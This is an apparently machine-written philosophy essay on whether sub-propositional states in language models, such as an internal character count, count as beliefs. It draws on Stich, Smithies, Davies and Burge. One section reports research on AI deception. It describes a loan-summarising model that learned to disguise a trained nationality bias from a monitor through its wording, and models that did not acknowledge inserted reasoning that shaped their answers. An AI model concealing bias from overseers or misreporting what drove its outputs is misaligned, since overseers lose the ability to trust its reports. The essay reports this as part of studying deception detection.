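# Whether sub-propositional representational states in AI systems count as beliefs

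## The question and the terms it needs

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue text with a fixed line width and break each line in the right place. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traced this skill to a running count of characters inside the model. The model may still be unable to give the right number when a user asks how many characters are in the line.

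People do something similar when they fill a birthday card and see, without counting, that the next word will not fit. Is the state behind such a response a belief? On the account that *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes as the most common in philosophy, a belief is an attitude towards the truth of a proposition. A running count of characters may not have a proposition as its content, and may be closer to visual perception before any judgment is made.

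### Representation, proposition and belief

A representation is an internal state that stands for something, as a street map does, and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. Engineers often use the word more loosely. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts its uses across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into three levels: a state may carry information about something, carry it in a form the system could use, or actually guide what the system does. At the first level, which is the loosest, a person's heart rate represents excitement. No state can be inaccurate by that standard, as the paper shows with glasses that flip the incoming image. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right, yet the wearer's visual state carries as much information about the object as it would without the glasses.

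Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the stricter notion exact. The information that a state R carries about a feature z is their mutual information,

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z),

where H(R) is the average surprise in learning the value of R, and H(R | z) is the surprise that remains once z is known. For R to represent z it is enough, on Yetman's account, that this quantity is above zero, that the system can exploit the information, that exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and that R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman's map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it. Nobody navigates by the ink, so the map represents streets only.

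Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain where a standard of correctness for representations could come from. Suppose flies, and sometimes bees, trigger a certain neural state in a frog. If the state meant whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Many theorists therefore hold that a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and that a history of selection determines this function. For a language model, training can serve as that history.

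A proposition is a complete content that can be true or false, such as *there is beer in the fridge*. The concept *fridge* alone is neither true nor false. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) sets out one standard view, on which concepts make up a proposition much as words make up a sentence, and their arrangement matters. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*.

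A propositional attitude is a state directed at a proposition. For example, someone can believe that there is beer in the fridge, want there to be some, or suppose for the sake of argument that there is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes beliefs, which are true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, from desires, which are satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it.

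The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. For example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is some in it. Most theorists pick out belief by its role in thought and action. Evidence typically produces it, the believer treats its content as settled when reasoning, and it steers action towards what the believer wants. Theorists disagree about what plays that role. Representationalists think it is an internal state with the right content. Their opponents, whom the encyclopedia calls superficialists, think it is a pattern of dispositions, much as extraversion is a pattern with no single state behind it. For a representationalist, the format of a model's internal states may decide whether it believes something, but a superficialist can answer that question without first determining the format.

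A sub-propositional state represents something without the structure of a complete proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* gives an example from Christopher Peacocke. A person looking at a mug across the table sees how far away it is well enough to reach for it, but does not see the distance in centimetres or inches. Fred Dretske drew a related contrast between carrying information in digital and analog form. A state carries the information that the mug is white in digital form if it carries no other information about the mug except what being white entails, and in analog form if it carries more. Seeing the mug, for example, also carries information about its shape, which the belief that it is white leaves out.

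Some philosophers would not draw the line here. Grzankowski argues that pictures have propositional content and differ from sentences only in their vehicle, the thing that carries the content. Robert Stalnaker treats propositions as sets of possible worlds, so on his view any state that rules out some ways the world might be has a proposition as its content. Chalmers counts even a mouse's map-like sense of place as a "generalized" propositional attitude. On any of these views, the character count already has propositional content of a sort. But a state with separable parts that can recur in other thoughts still differs in structure from a state that works like the needle on a dial, and "sub-propositional" marks that difference.

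### What goes on inside a language model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and revises the list through a series of layers, each of which can add information from earlier tokens. From the last layer, it computes a probability for every possible next token. These lists are the model's activations, and they last only as long as the computation. The model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed afterwards. Chalmers connects the weights with standing beliefs and the activations with judgments that are active at the moment. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and a model would hold such a standing belief in its weights.

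Researchers use probes to find out what information a model's activations carry. Millière and Buckner use grammar as their example. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model continues with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. To learn whether the model represents the subject's number, researchers train a simple classifier, the probe, to tell singular from plural using only the activations. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information is there, though the model might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers erase or change the number information, leave the rest alone, and check whether the model gets the verbs wrong, as it did in one such experiment from 2022.

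The same tools can test for misrepresentation. Suppose the model produces a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe detects "plural" in the activations, and shifting them towards "singular" produces the correct verb, then an internal state that misrepresented the subject as plural probably caused the mistake.

Many recent models also write out reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is part of the model's output, not a view of its activations. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct.

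### Four questions about one state

When people ask whether a model "knows" how long a line is, they may have any of four questions in mind.

One question is whether the state represents anything. Probes and interventions provide direct evidence on this. For example, changing the model's character count changes where it breaks the line, which is good evidence that the count represents something. Another question is whether the state has propositional structure. The count might have one part for *this line* and another for *holds 42 characters*, or it might be only a magnitude. Tyler Burge uses propositional structure to distinguish propositional thought from perception.

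Inferential integration is a state's capacity to combine with a system's other beliefs to yield new ones. The philosopher Stephen Stich made it one of his tests for belief. Somebody who believes that a line holds 42 characters can conclude that it is too long for a label, or that two such lines come to 84. The model combines its character count with the line width and the length of the next word, but all of this serves one task. It resembles a small piece of reasoning, but so does a thermostat's comparison of two temperatures.

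Reportability is a system's capacity to report the content of one of its states when asked. Yetman says explicitly that a representation need not be conscious or open to introspection, so a system's failure to report a state does not settle whether that state is a representation. It also does not settle what structure the state has, as the human examples in this table illustrate.

| | The person can report it | The person cannot report it |
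|---|---|---|
| **Propositional** | The belief that there is beer in the fridge | The conclusion *I am not very afraid of snakes*, in someone whose behaviour shows it but whose answers do not |
| **Sub-propositional** | The distance of a mug, which a person can convey by "about that far" | The convergence of parallel lines, which the visual system uses to judge depth |

The snake example comes from a 1967 experiment discussed in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). People with a fear of snakes watched slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The beat sped up before electric shocks and stayed steady when a snake appeared. These subjects later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but thought they were just noise. The usual explanation is that they inferred they could not be so afraid of snakes, since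 their hearts had not raced. Yet when the experimenters asked how frightened of snakes they were, their answers did not reflect this conclusion. A sceptic could reply that their fear simply dropped, without involving a proposition. The first explanation is still coherent, which is all that the cell requires.

In the mug example, the sentence "it is about that far away" has propositional structure, but the visual state it reports does not. In a model, a state and the report of it are easy to confuse because the model reports everything in words. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed a model's activations without changing the visible text, then asked the model whether a disturbance had occurred and where. A correct answer is a proposition, but the disturbance it reports is only a change in some lists of numbers.

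### Three ways to fail to report

A model that omits a feature from its output may still be able to report it when asked, just as someone who describes a new flat without giving the ceiling height could usually give it on request. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the model can't report the feature. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests prompted and unprompted reports separately. In one part, researchers altered a model's internal computation and immediately asked about the change. In another, they didn't ask about the change, so the model had to volunteer any report.

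Inability to report the feature is a different failure, which shows up only when a model is asked about it directly. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) tested 11 models by asking how many words were in a short English sentence or how many characters were in a short Chinese one. The models were right at least 95 percent of the time for lengths of one or two, but their average accuracy at ten was below 20 percent. A model that answers wrongly may hold a count that it cannot state, or it may hold no count at all.

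*RepProbe* (2026) separates the two explanations for models that process videos of repeated actions. The researchers compared the model's own count of the repetitions with the count a linear probe read from the final layer, and the probe was far more accurate. The model's output stage is also a linear map over those activations, so the probe could not perform any computation that the model couldn't, although the probe was trained on the correct counts. The same gap appears with text. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), a probe recovered the length of word lists with at least 85 percent accuracy at every length except one, where its accuracy was 75 percent, while the accuracy of the model's own answers fell to between 0 and 25 percent at odd lengths.

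None of this is a fixed limit of language models. *The Position Curse* (2026) tested whether Qwen3.5 models could say how many items were in a short sequence. The 2-billion-parameter model was right 78 percent of the time, and the 9-billion-parameter model was right every time. Any claim that a state is unreportable therefore needs to specify the model and the task.

The remaining failure is that a system may report a feature correctly and still be unable to report that the feature affected its decision. Nisbett and Wilson collected many human examples and proposed that people explain their behaviour by consulting a theory about what would plausibly cause it. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one, so even a correct report of influence may involve no introspection. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment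 in which researchers inserted sentences into a model's chain of thought that told it to leave an expected name, such as Einstein, out of its answer. Some of the inserted reasons were mild and others declared hatred of humans. The insertions shaped the answers, but the models tended not to acknowledge this.

This last failure is compatible with full belief about the feature. A loan officer may know that an applicant is foreign, and say so when asked, without realizing that this made the assessment harsher.

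### Why the answer matters

Lying is usually defined as stating what one believes to be false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. They argue that labelling an example as strategic requires claims about the model's own beliefs and goals. In one of their cases, a model that summarises loan applications was rewarded in training for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might plan to conceal its bias from the monitor, or it might have a reflex that links certain nationalities to harsher words. Smith and colleagues expect the reflex, because the training was so narrow, but say that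 only further investigation could tell. A state that registers nationality and affects only the wording could be enough for the reflex, while a plan to conceal would need something much more like a belief.

Other definitions avoid the issue. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a behaviour as deceptive if it induces false beliefs in others and benefits the system, whatever the system's mental states. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) follows Ward and colleagues in replacing belief with "acceptance", by which an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it observes that the proposition is true and would act differently if it observed that the proposition was false. By that standard, a model that breaks lines at the right width believes that the line is full. Such definitions are practical for classifying risks but, as *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026)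 argues, too coarse to explain why a model selected the misleading behaviour.

Belief also enters into some accounts of moral status. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that certain existing AI systems have wellbeing, meaning that things can go better or worse for them, and that they need not be conscious to have it. The argument starts from beliefs and desires. Its main examples are "language agents", programs that add a written memory and a planning routine to a language model. One agent in a simulated town had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party and invited the other residents. Its beliefs were sentences in a text file, so they had a more obvious propositional structure than a character count does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that some dispositional theories would also grant beliefs to a simple learning program that adjusts to its surroundings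 in pursuit of a goal. Anyone who accepts such a low standard and bases moral status on belief and desire has to take a very large number of existing programs into account. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They think that the satisfaction of desires is one important part of what makes an entity capable of being harmed, and that consciousness may be needed as well.

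## Philosophical tests that separate beliefs from lesser states

A standard of belief that a simple learning program can meet excludes very little. Philosophers have proposed stricter ones, mostly with people in mind, and much of the debate goes back to Stich's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). Stich pointed out that earlier psychological states often help to produce a belief, and that these states hold information but few people would call them beliefs. He named them subdoxastic states, from the Greek word for belief.

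### Access and integration

Stich's main example is grammar. After seeing a few samples, people with no training in linguistics can sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones very consistently. They believe a given sentence is grammatical, but they can't say how they reached that belief. Their minds presumably store information about the grammar of their language, and this information is subdoxastic.

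In another example, Julesz showed each eye a pattern of random black and white dots. When the two patterns were identical, people saw no depth. When Julesz shifted a section of one pattern sideways, that section seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. The viewers' visual systems must have measured the mismatch between the two images, but the viewers knew only that some dots looked nearer. In a third case, Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of the same face, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. The men found the retouched face more attractive but generally could not point to any difference between the pictures.

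Stich argues that these states differ from beliefs partly because people lack access to them. If a cooperative adult believes something and is asked about it, the adult will generally say that it is so. Adults can also say that they believe it, which is a separate ability, since toddlers will agree with what they believe but often cannot answer the question "Do you believe that?" Even a person who is paralysed, or who intends to lie, will usually become aware of the belief on hearing the question. Nobody has this kind of access to the rules of their own grammar, because if people did, writing a grammar would be far easier.

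Psychoanalysis describes beliefs that patients cannot bring to mind, which seem to be counterexamples to the idea that beliefs are accessible to awareness. Stich therefore asks whether a person would have access to a state if nothing interfered. A state might still be a belief if some mechanism actively blocks access to it. Stich is much more reluctant to recognise beliefs that by their nature have no route to awareness.

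Access does not settle the case of the photographs, however. Some of the men might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them, and people are unaware of most of their ordinary beliefs until something prompts them. Stich thinks a question about your mother's maiden name brings up a belief you already had, whereas a question about the pupils would lead the men to form a new one. To justify treating the two cases differently, he needs a second test, inferential integration.

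Beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", in Stich's phrase: given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help to produce almost any other. A subdoxastic state can lead to only a narrow range of beliefs. Suppose that R is a rule of English grammar, and that the mind of an ordinary speaker represents R and uses it to understand sentences. The speaker then comes to believe the following conditional:

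If R, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken.

Someone who believed R would now have both premises of a simple argument, and would probably conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The ordinary speaker draws no such conclusion. The speaker's mind uses the stored rule every time the speaker hears a sentence, but the speaker cannot use it as a premise. A linguist who believes R will draw the conclusion, even if R is false and no speaker's mind contains such a rule. The speaker already has the information, but it is not available to general reasoning.

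Lesser states are also isolated from inferences that start with beliefs. A person could come to believe that a dot on the left retina is slightly displaced because a trusted researcher said so or an instrument showed it. But probably no belief could lead by inference to the matching state in the visual system, which depends on what reaches the eyes.

Stich allows that subdoxastic states have content. On his account, a state represents that p if it resembles the belief that p in some interesting way, for example in its causes or effects. The speaker's stored rule can therefore have a complete proposition as its content and still not be a belief. The term "subdoxastic" describes a state's role, while "sub-propositional" describes its structure. A language model's character count could be subdoxastic without being sub-propositional, or the reverse.

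### Harman's case for beliefs all the way down

Gilbert Harman had sketched a view in *Thought* (1973) that would eliminate Stich's distinction. People judge how far away an object is from cues such as overlapping surfaces and changes in texture. Harman thinks it is as natural to call this inference as it is to say that a computer infers. Because the inference helps determine how things look, its data cannot be facts about how things look. Harman concludes that the data are the stimulations of the sense organs, and that there is some reason to say perceivers believe these data, since they use them as people use beliefs in inference.

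Stich agrees that early perceptual processes may well involve inference, but he wants evidence that they resemble ordinary reasoning, however natural it is to call them inferences. He rejects the assumption that only beliefs can take part in inference. If inferences in the visual system start from states that are not beliefs, then inference relates more kinds of state than people had thought.

Stich argues that the old boundary between beliefs and other states separates states that differ psychologically. His disagreement with Harman is therefore more than verbal, though it can look as if Harman is just stretching the word "belief" and Stich the word "inference". Anyone who adopted Harman's usage would soon need a new word for the states that people can report and reason from.

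Harman also has trouble saying which beliefs the stimulations are. He concedes that perceivers do not believe that their retinas are stimulated in a certain way, because most people know nothing about their retinas. He suggests instead that the content of the beliefs may be impossible to put into words. Stich sees no need for such mysterious content, because the state can represent an ordinary fact about the retina without the perceiver believing it.

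The same dispute arises for language models. A model's use of its character count to place a line break is an inference in Harman's extended sense. On Harman's principle, the count would then be a belief, and so would almost any intermediate result in any computer program. Stich's reply avoids this outcome but doesn't explain why its two tests should agree. He suspected that a single mechanism was behind both but could not say what it was.

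### When the two tests disagree

Declan Smithies, in a blog post also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, summarises an argument from the book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019) that makes access the basic test for belief. A person who believes both a claim and its negation is irrational, but someone isn't irrational for believing that a grammatical principle is false while their own language system represents it as true. To explain why beliefs are subject to rational requirements and subdoxastic states are not, Smithies looks at cases in which a state has only one of Stich's two features.

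In one case, a person has access to R, in that they would judge it true on considering it, but cannot reason from it. They believe that if R is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but have no tendency to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies finds this irrational, because anyone who is ready to judge that R is true and accepts the conditional is committed to the conclusion. A state that creates such a commitment is a belief, so access is enough for belief even without integration.

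In the other case, the person's representation of R is freely available for reasoning but never becomes conscious. The person concludes that Chomsky is mistaken, although they would not judge R to be true if they considered it. Smithies finds this irrational too, because the person relies on a premise they are not prepared to endorse. The representation gives them no rational basis for the conclusion, so it is not a belief, even if it combines well with other states.

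Smithies concludes that to believe something is to be disposed to judge it true when you consider the question. Judgment here means a conscious experience, one that feels like something to have. The belief itself need not be conscious, and it persists through dreamless sleep. Smithies also argues that any state that can justify beliefs about the world must also justify beliefs about itself. Otherwise, a person might have justification to believe something of the form "p, and I don't have justification to believe that p", which Smithies thinks is impossible.

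The published reply, Malmgren's *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, objects that the cases leave out too much. When a person has access to R but does not reason from it, an injury may be blocking an inference that would otherwise take place. The state would then still be integrated in the sense that matters, just as Stich allowed that a blocked belief is still a belief. Smithies cites Capgras delusion, in which patients say that an impostor has replaced their spouse but often fail to draw the obvious consequences, as a real example of access without integration. Malmgren gives the same diagnosis here, since the delusion very plausibly stems from damage to normal functions.

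If instead nothing is blocking the inference, and human minds are built without that connection, it is much less clear that the person is irrational. Malmgren doubts that rationality can require mental operations that people could perform only by substantially rebuilding their minds.

Malmgren also distinguishes integration from the demands of rationality, which Smithies's argument conflates. Integration is a causal fact about which states tend to produce which others. The demands of rationality are norms, and a state could meet them by luck without being integrated. Judgments about who is irrational therefore do not directly establish what belief consists in. Malmgren prefers a mixed view, on which a few dispositions are essential to belief and enough others must accompany them. One plausible candidate for an essential disposition is some tendency to change one's mind in response to evidence,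 at least when nothing interferes.

These objections weaken the claim that access is sufficient for belief more than the claim that it is necessary. Malmgren also holds that a state must be consciously accessible to count as justified or unjustified. Malmgren takes access to be availability to introspection and self-reflection, whereas Smithies takes it to be a disposition to have conscious experiences. This difference matters a great deal for AI systems. Researchers can test whether a model can report and reflect on a state, but on Smithies's account even a perfect report would not show that the model believes anything unless the model also has conscious experiences.

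### Concepts as the deeper difference

Martin Davies, a philosopher of mind and language, suspected that access and integration were both symptoms of something else. Skidelsky's *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico* (2007) gives three reasons why Davies found access inadequate as a test. First, some beliefs seem to be unconscious, and if they still count as beliefs because a mechanism blocks access to them, someone could say the same of a stored rule of grammar. Second, people reason in patterns they cannot state. In Jerry Fodor's example, someone argues from "if p then q" and "p" to "q" and can give the premises as reasons, but cannot formulate the general rule. Third, conscious experience includes much more than beliefs and other attitudes.

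Davies's solution was to reinterpret access. On his account, a person has access to a state's content if being in that state enables them to think thoughts with that content, which requires the relevant concepts. Beliefs therefore differ from subdoxastic states in having conceptual content. For example, an ordinary speaker whose mind stores a rule about noun phrases may have no concept of a noun phrase.

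The idea of non-conceptual content comes from Gareth Evans, who also gave a condition that anything made of concepts should meet, known as the generality constraint. In its simplest form:

Whoever can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can also think that *a* is *G*.

Someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the bath is full can also think that the kettle is full, even if they don't believe it and never have occasion to think it. This is because thinking about the kettle and thinking about being full are separate abilities, and a person who has both can combine them. Millière and Buckner describe the counterpart in language, where anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Linguists and philosophers call this systematicity.

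If Davies is right, Stich's two features go together because both depend on a belief being made up of concepts. The belief that R and the belief that if R then Chomsky is mistaken have a component in common, which allows a person to combine them and infer that Chomsky is mistaken. A person who has the concepts in R can also consider whether R is true and report the answer. The visual system's record of a displaced dot has no components that could appear in a thought about kettles. Tyler Burge's criterion, discussed in the next section, also concerns the structure of a state.

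Skidelsky argues that the conceptual test nevertheless fails to draw a principled line on either of two plausible readings of what Davies requires of one. Skidelsky agrees with Davies that the access test draws no principled line either, but thinks most of Davies's reasons are poor. Fodor's example, for instance, concerns a process of reasoning, and a defender of the access test can say that it applies only to states. Even if grammatical rules are processes, they need represented information to work on, and that information still belongs to states that speakers cannot report.

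Even a car's dashboard satisfies the generality constraint as stated. If the display can show that the driver's door is open and that the passenger's door is shut, it can also show that the driver's door is shut, and it can recombine everything else in its small repertoire in the same way. A defender will say that the constraint applies only to thinkers and that a dashboard doesn't think, but this assumes we already know which systems have thoughts, which the test was supposed to help decide. The alternative is to require a wide enough repertoire, which makes the difference between beliefs and lesser states a matter of degree.

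Integration is a matter of degree too, and Stich says only that subdoxastic states are "largely" isolated, so there is no sharp boundary. The tests are still useful, because a state that feeds one task differs greatly from a state that can bear on almost anything a person thinks about. But a claim about a language model should specify which combinations the model can make, because "conceptual" on its own could cover anything from a dashboard to a person.

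### Tacit knowledge and the Eiffel Tower

Davies also worked on a less demanding notion, tacit knowledge, meant to apply to systems that contain no written-out rules. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have it. Tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores a statement of the rule and looks it up, as an expert system does. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever is going on inside. Conformity is easy to achieve, and a system can conform to more than one rule at once. For example, a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform both to a rule about ear shape and to a rule about pupil shape, and its behaviour on those pictures will not show which rule describes its workings.

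Tacit knowledge requires a particular causal structure inside the system. Budding explains Davies's three constraints with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

The constraint of semantic description requires that the network's inputs and outputs stand for something, as sentences and city names do. Causal systematicity, the main constraint, requires the processing to follow the pattern of meaning. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to" depend on the same fact, so a single internal component should take both to "Paris". A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers but fail this constraint. Interventions can distinguish the two networks, because changing a shared component alters every answer about the tower, while changing one memorised sentence alters only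 that answer. Such interventions also help answer W. V. Quine's question of how anyone could tell which of the many rules that fit a speaker's behaviour is guiding it.

Syntactic structure, which here is unrelated to grammar, requires that inputs with a related meaning share some physical property that sends them to the same component. Davies thought neural networks would fail this requirement. In the networks he considered, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" would differ from the one in "a cup of coffee", so the processing would have no common property to respond to.

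Budding proposes weakening the constraint. A modern language model places words with similar meanings close together in its activation space, and this closeness may be enough for them to undergo the same processing. This is an empirical question, and the main evidence comes from Meng and colleagues (2022). They corrupted a model's activations until it could no longer complete sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored the activations piece by piece to find which ones brought back the correct answer. Components in the middle layers mattered most. Meng and colleagues then rewrote the weights of one such component so that it linked the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edited model also gave the new location when prompts were paraphrased, and its answers on other subjects mostly stayed the same.

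That is roughly what causal systematicity predicts, although the results were not perfect. But Budding also reports that when Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, edits elsewhere in the network succeeded about as well as edits where the fact appeared to be. A fact may therefore be spread over several layers, and the search for its location may find only part of the relevant structure. The case for tacit knowledge requires a common cause, which need not be in a single location, and a successful edit could in principle create a new route to the answer without revealing the old one.

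The Eiffel Tower case does not appear to be sub-propositional, because *The Eiffel Tower is in Rome* is a proposition and the edited model can output it. The content also supports some inferences. Budding describes a model, edited to put the tower in Berlin, that generated the claim that people walking there would pass the Brandenburg Gate. On Stich's tests, this state looks more like a belief than like a stored rule of grammar. A sceptic could still say that the component only links one name to another, and that the proposition comes from the people who describe it. Davies's constraints cannot settle whether the sceptic is right, because they do not require the internal component to have a describable meaning of its own.

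The character count from the previous section is a better test case. Lines with entirely different words can have the same length, and the same count then guides where the model breaks them. This is the kind of common cause Davies required, and it doesn't have to involve a proposition. Tacit knowledge can therefore include both beliefs and states that fall short of belief. Budding deliberately leaves open whether tacit knowledge amounts to anything stronger, and mentions two reasons for doubt that recall Stich and Davies: people often lack the concepts to express what they tacitly know, and they can use it only in particular circumstances.

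### Norms of belief

A different argument would exclude language models from having any beliefs. Many philosophers hold that belief is subject to a norm, for example that it is correct to believe something only if it is true. Camila Hernandez Flowerman distinguishes three views about such norms. Some philosophers deny that they exist. Others, whom she calls mere constitutivists, accept a norm only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, perhaps in the way that the concept of a chess bishop includes moving diagonally. Normativists think the norm has more force. Hernandez Flowerman argues that if either mere constitutivism or normativism is correct, language models cannot have beliefs or intentions, given how they are structured.

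*Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein and Robert Brandom to offer one explanation of why the structure of beliefs should matter. A falling stone conforms to a law of physics but does not follow it. A person who says that a line holds 42 characters commits to accepting that it holds more than 40, and to withdrawing the claim if a recount gives 38. According to the commentary, language models produce text that fits such patterns because of statistical regularities, but they do not take part in the practice in which people make commitments and hold each other to them.

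One reply is that this argument confuses how a model was trained with what it does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a model only predicts tokens because training rewarded it for predicting them. A model trained on statistical regularities might have acquired a process that revises its answers in response to reasons, and only examining the trained model can show whether it has. Requiring believers to participate in a social practice may also be too strong. Toddlers agree with statements before they can say that they believe them, and they can hardly hold anyone to a commitment. If toddlers have beliefs, a believer can be subject to a norm without understanding it.

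Training may also supply a modest norm. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that predicting the next token gives a model's states only a function within language, but that later training on human preferences can select states because they contribute to factually accurate answers. Such a state has a function that it can fail to perform. This might satisfy a mere constitutivist, who requires only a standard of correctness. A normativist will probably also require a believer who ought to meet that standard, which a selected function does not obviously provide.

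*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) resists the demanding conception of belief, arguing that everyday practice gives some defeasible reason to attribute beliefs to language models, provided that we understand belief in metaphysically undemanding terms. Normativists reply that belief cannot be understood that way, so the dispute mostly concerns the nature of belief and has very little to do with the facts about models. If the argument from norms succeeds, it applies equally to every state in a model. It would exclude the stored fact about the Eiffel Tower as well as the character count, so it does not help distinguish them.

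### Verdicts on a state that the system cannot report

Suppose that a state guides what a system does, but the system fails to report its content when asked. The tests give different results:

| Test | Is the state a belief? |
|---|---|
| Access | No, unless something is blocking a report that the system could otherwise make |
| Inferential integration | Only if the system can reason from the state outside its usual task |
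| Disposition to make conscious judgments | No, if the system is not disposed to judge the content true, however widely it uses the state |
| Conceptual content | Unsettled: the system may lack the concepts, or may have them and fail to produce the answer |
| Tacit knowledge | Unsettled: the state can be tacit knowledge whether or not it is a belief |
| Norms of belief | No, for any state in a language model, if the argument succeeds |

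The exception in the first row could apply to a model trained not to discuss a subject. Its silence may resemble the blocked access that Stich allowed for, and the state behind it could still be a belief. A model that never had any route from its character count to its answers is more like the speaker with a stored grammar. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that belief depends on actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, so a failure to report is one missing disposition among many. People's implicit attitudes raise the same difficulty, because they can affect what people do without appearing in what they say.

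Stich's grammar example suggests an experiment. Researchers could tell a model to reply in French if the line above holds more than 40 characters, and prevent it from recounting the characters. If the model breaks its lines correctly but chooses the language at random, its count resembles the rule in the speaker's head. If it chooses the language correctly but still cannot report whether the line holds more than 40 characters, it resembles Smithies's second case, in which a person reasons from a premise that they would not endorse. In that case, Stich's integration test would count in favour of belief, but Smithies would say the model has no such belief.

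## Burge's divide between perceptual and propositional representation

Davies traced the difference between beliefs and lesser states to concepts. Tyler Burge, an American philosopher of mind and language, also sorts states by their structure, but he starts at a much lower level, with light reaching the eye. He explained how representation begins in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) and summarized the scheme in *Reply to Block* (2014). The lowest level is informational registration, which represents nothing. The three levels above it are representational: perception, pre-conceptual cognition and propositional thought.

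### From registration to perception

When light from a white mug reaches your retina, cells there respond. The light causes their response, the response correlates with the light, and responding in this way is the cells' function. Burge calls such a state informational registration. It has no accuracy conditions, meaning that nothing in the nature of the state determines how the world must be for it to be accurate. If you press on your eyeball, the same cells may fire without any light. You could call this a mistake, but you don't need to in order to explain everything the cells did.

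The retina's response also doesn't determine what the viewer is looking at. A small mug nearby and a large mug further away can cast the same image, and a grey mug in bright light can reflect as much light as a white one in the shade. Burge holds that the defining task of perception is to overcome this problem, according to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

Perceptual constancies overcome it. These are capacities to represent a thing or a property as the same even when the stimulation from it varies widely. The mug looks white at noon and at dusk, and it looks the same size as you walk towards it. Gross, in *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation*, gives the example of a newspaper. Black print outdoors reflects far more light than white paper indoors, yet the print looks black in both places.

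Burge holds that constancies are sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. They matter because vision science explains them partly in terms of accuracy, which played no part in the explanation of the retina. An account of how the visual system works out the mug's colour has to mention the colour the system arrives at and whether the mug really has it, since the process that gets the colour right in ordinary light goes wrong in predictable ways under unusual conditions.

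Gross describes a similar-looking case that Burge excludes. A salmon on its way to its breeding grounds swings its head from side to side, samples the water for chemical traces from its earlier journey to the sea, and turns towards the stronger concentration. It holds its course while the water around it changes, so it has a kind of constancy. But the sampling and turning fully explain this behavior without assuming that the salmon represents its breeding grounds as lying in that direction, so Burge counts this as registration.

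This makes constancy a poor test for settling disputes about which systems represent. The salmon and the eye both keep something steady through change, and Burge must already assume that only the eye's constancy involves representation to explain why only the eye's is perceptual. Gross notes that Burge accepts this. In practice, Burge asks whether the best explanation of a system needs states that can be accurate or inaccurate, and competent scientists can disagree about that.

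Burge also rejects the idea that a history of selection is enough to give a state its content, which many theorists rely on in cases like the frog and the flies. Suppose an animal's predator detector often goes off when no predator is near, and the false alarms make the animal stronger and more agile, so that the detector's errors help it survive. Burge concludes, in an argument reported in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that accuracy and biological success are separate standards. A defender of the selection view could answer that the detector evolved because of the occasions when a predator was there. Burge would reply that selection favors the animal's response, whether or not the detection behind it is accurate.

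### What perception leaves behind

When someone walks between you and the mug, you briefly lose sight of it, but you keep track of it and expect it to reappear in the same place. Burge puts this short-term memory, this anticipation, and the states that guide your hand towards the handle on the same level as perception. All of them have a similar format and belong to a particular sense, such as sight or touch. Burge thinks an animal has all of them if it has any.

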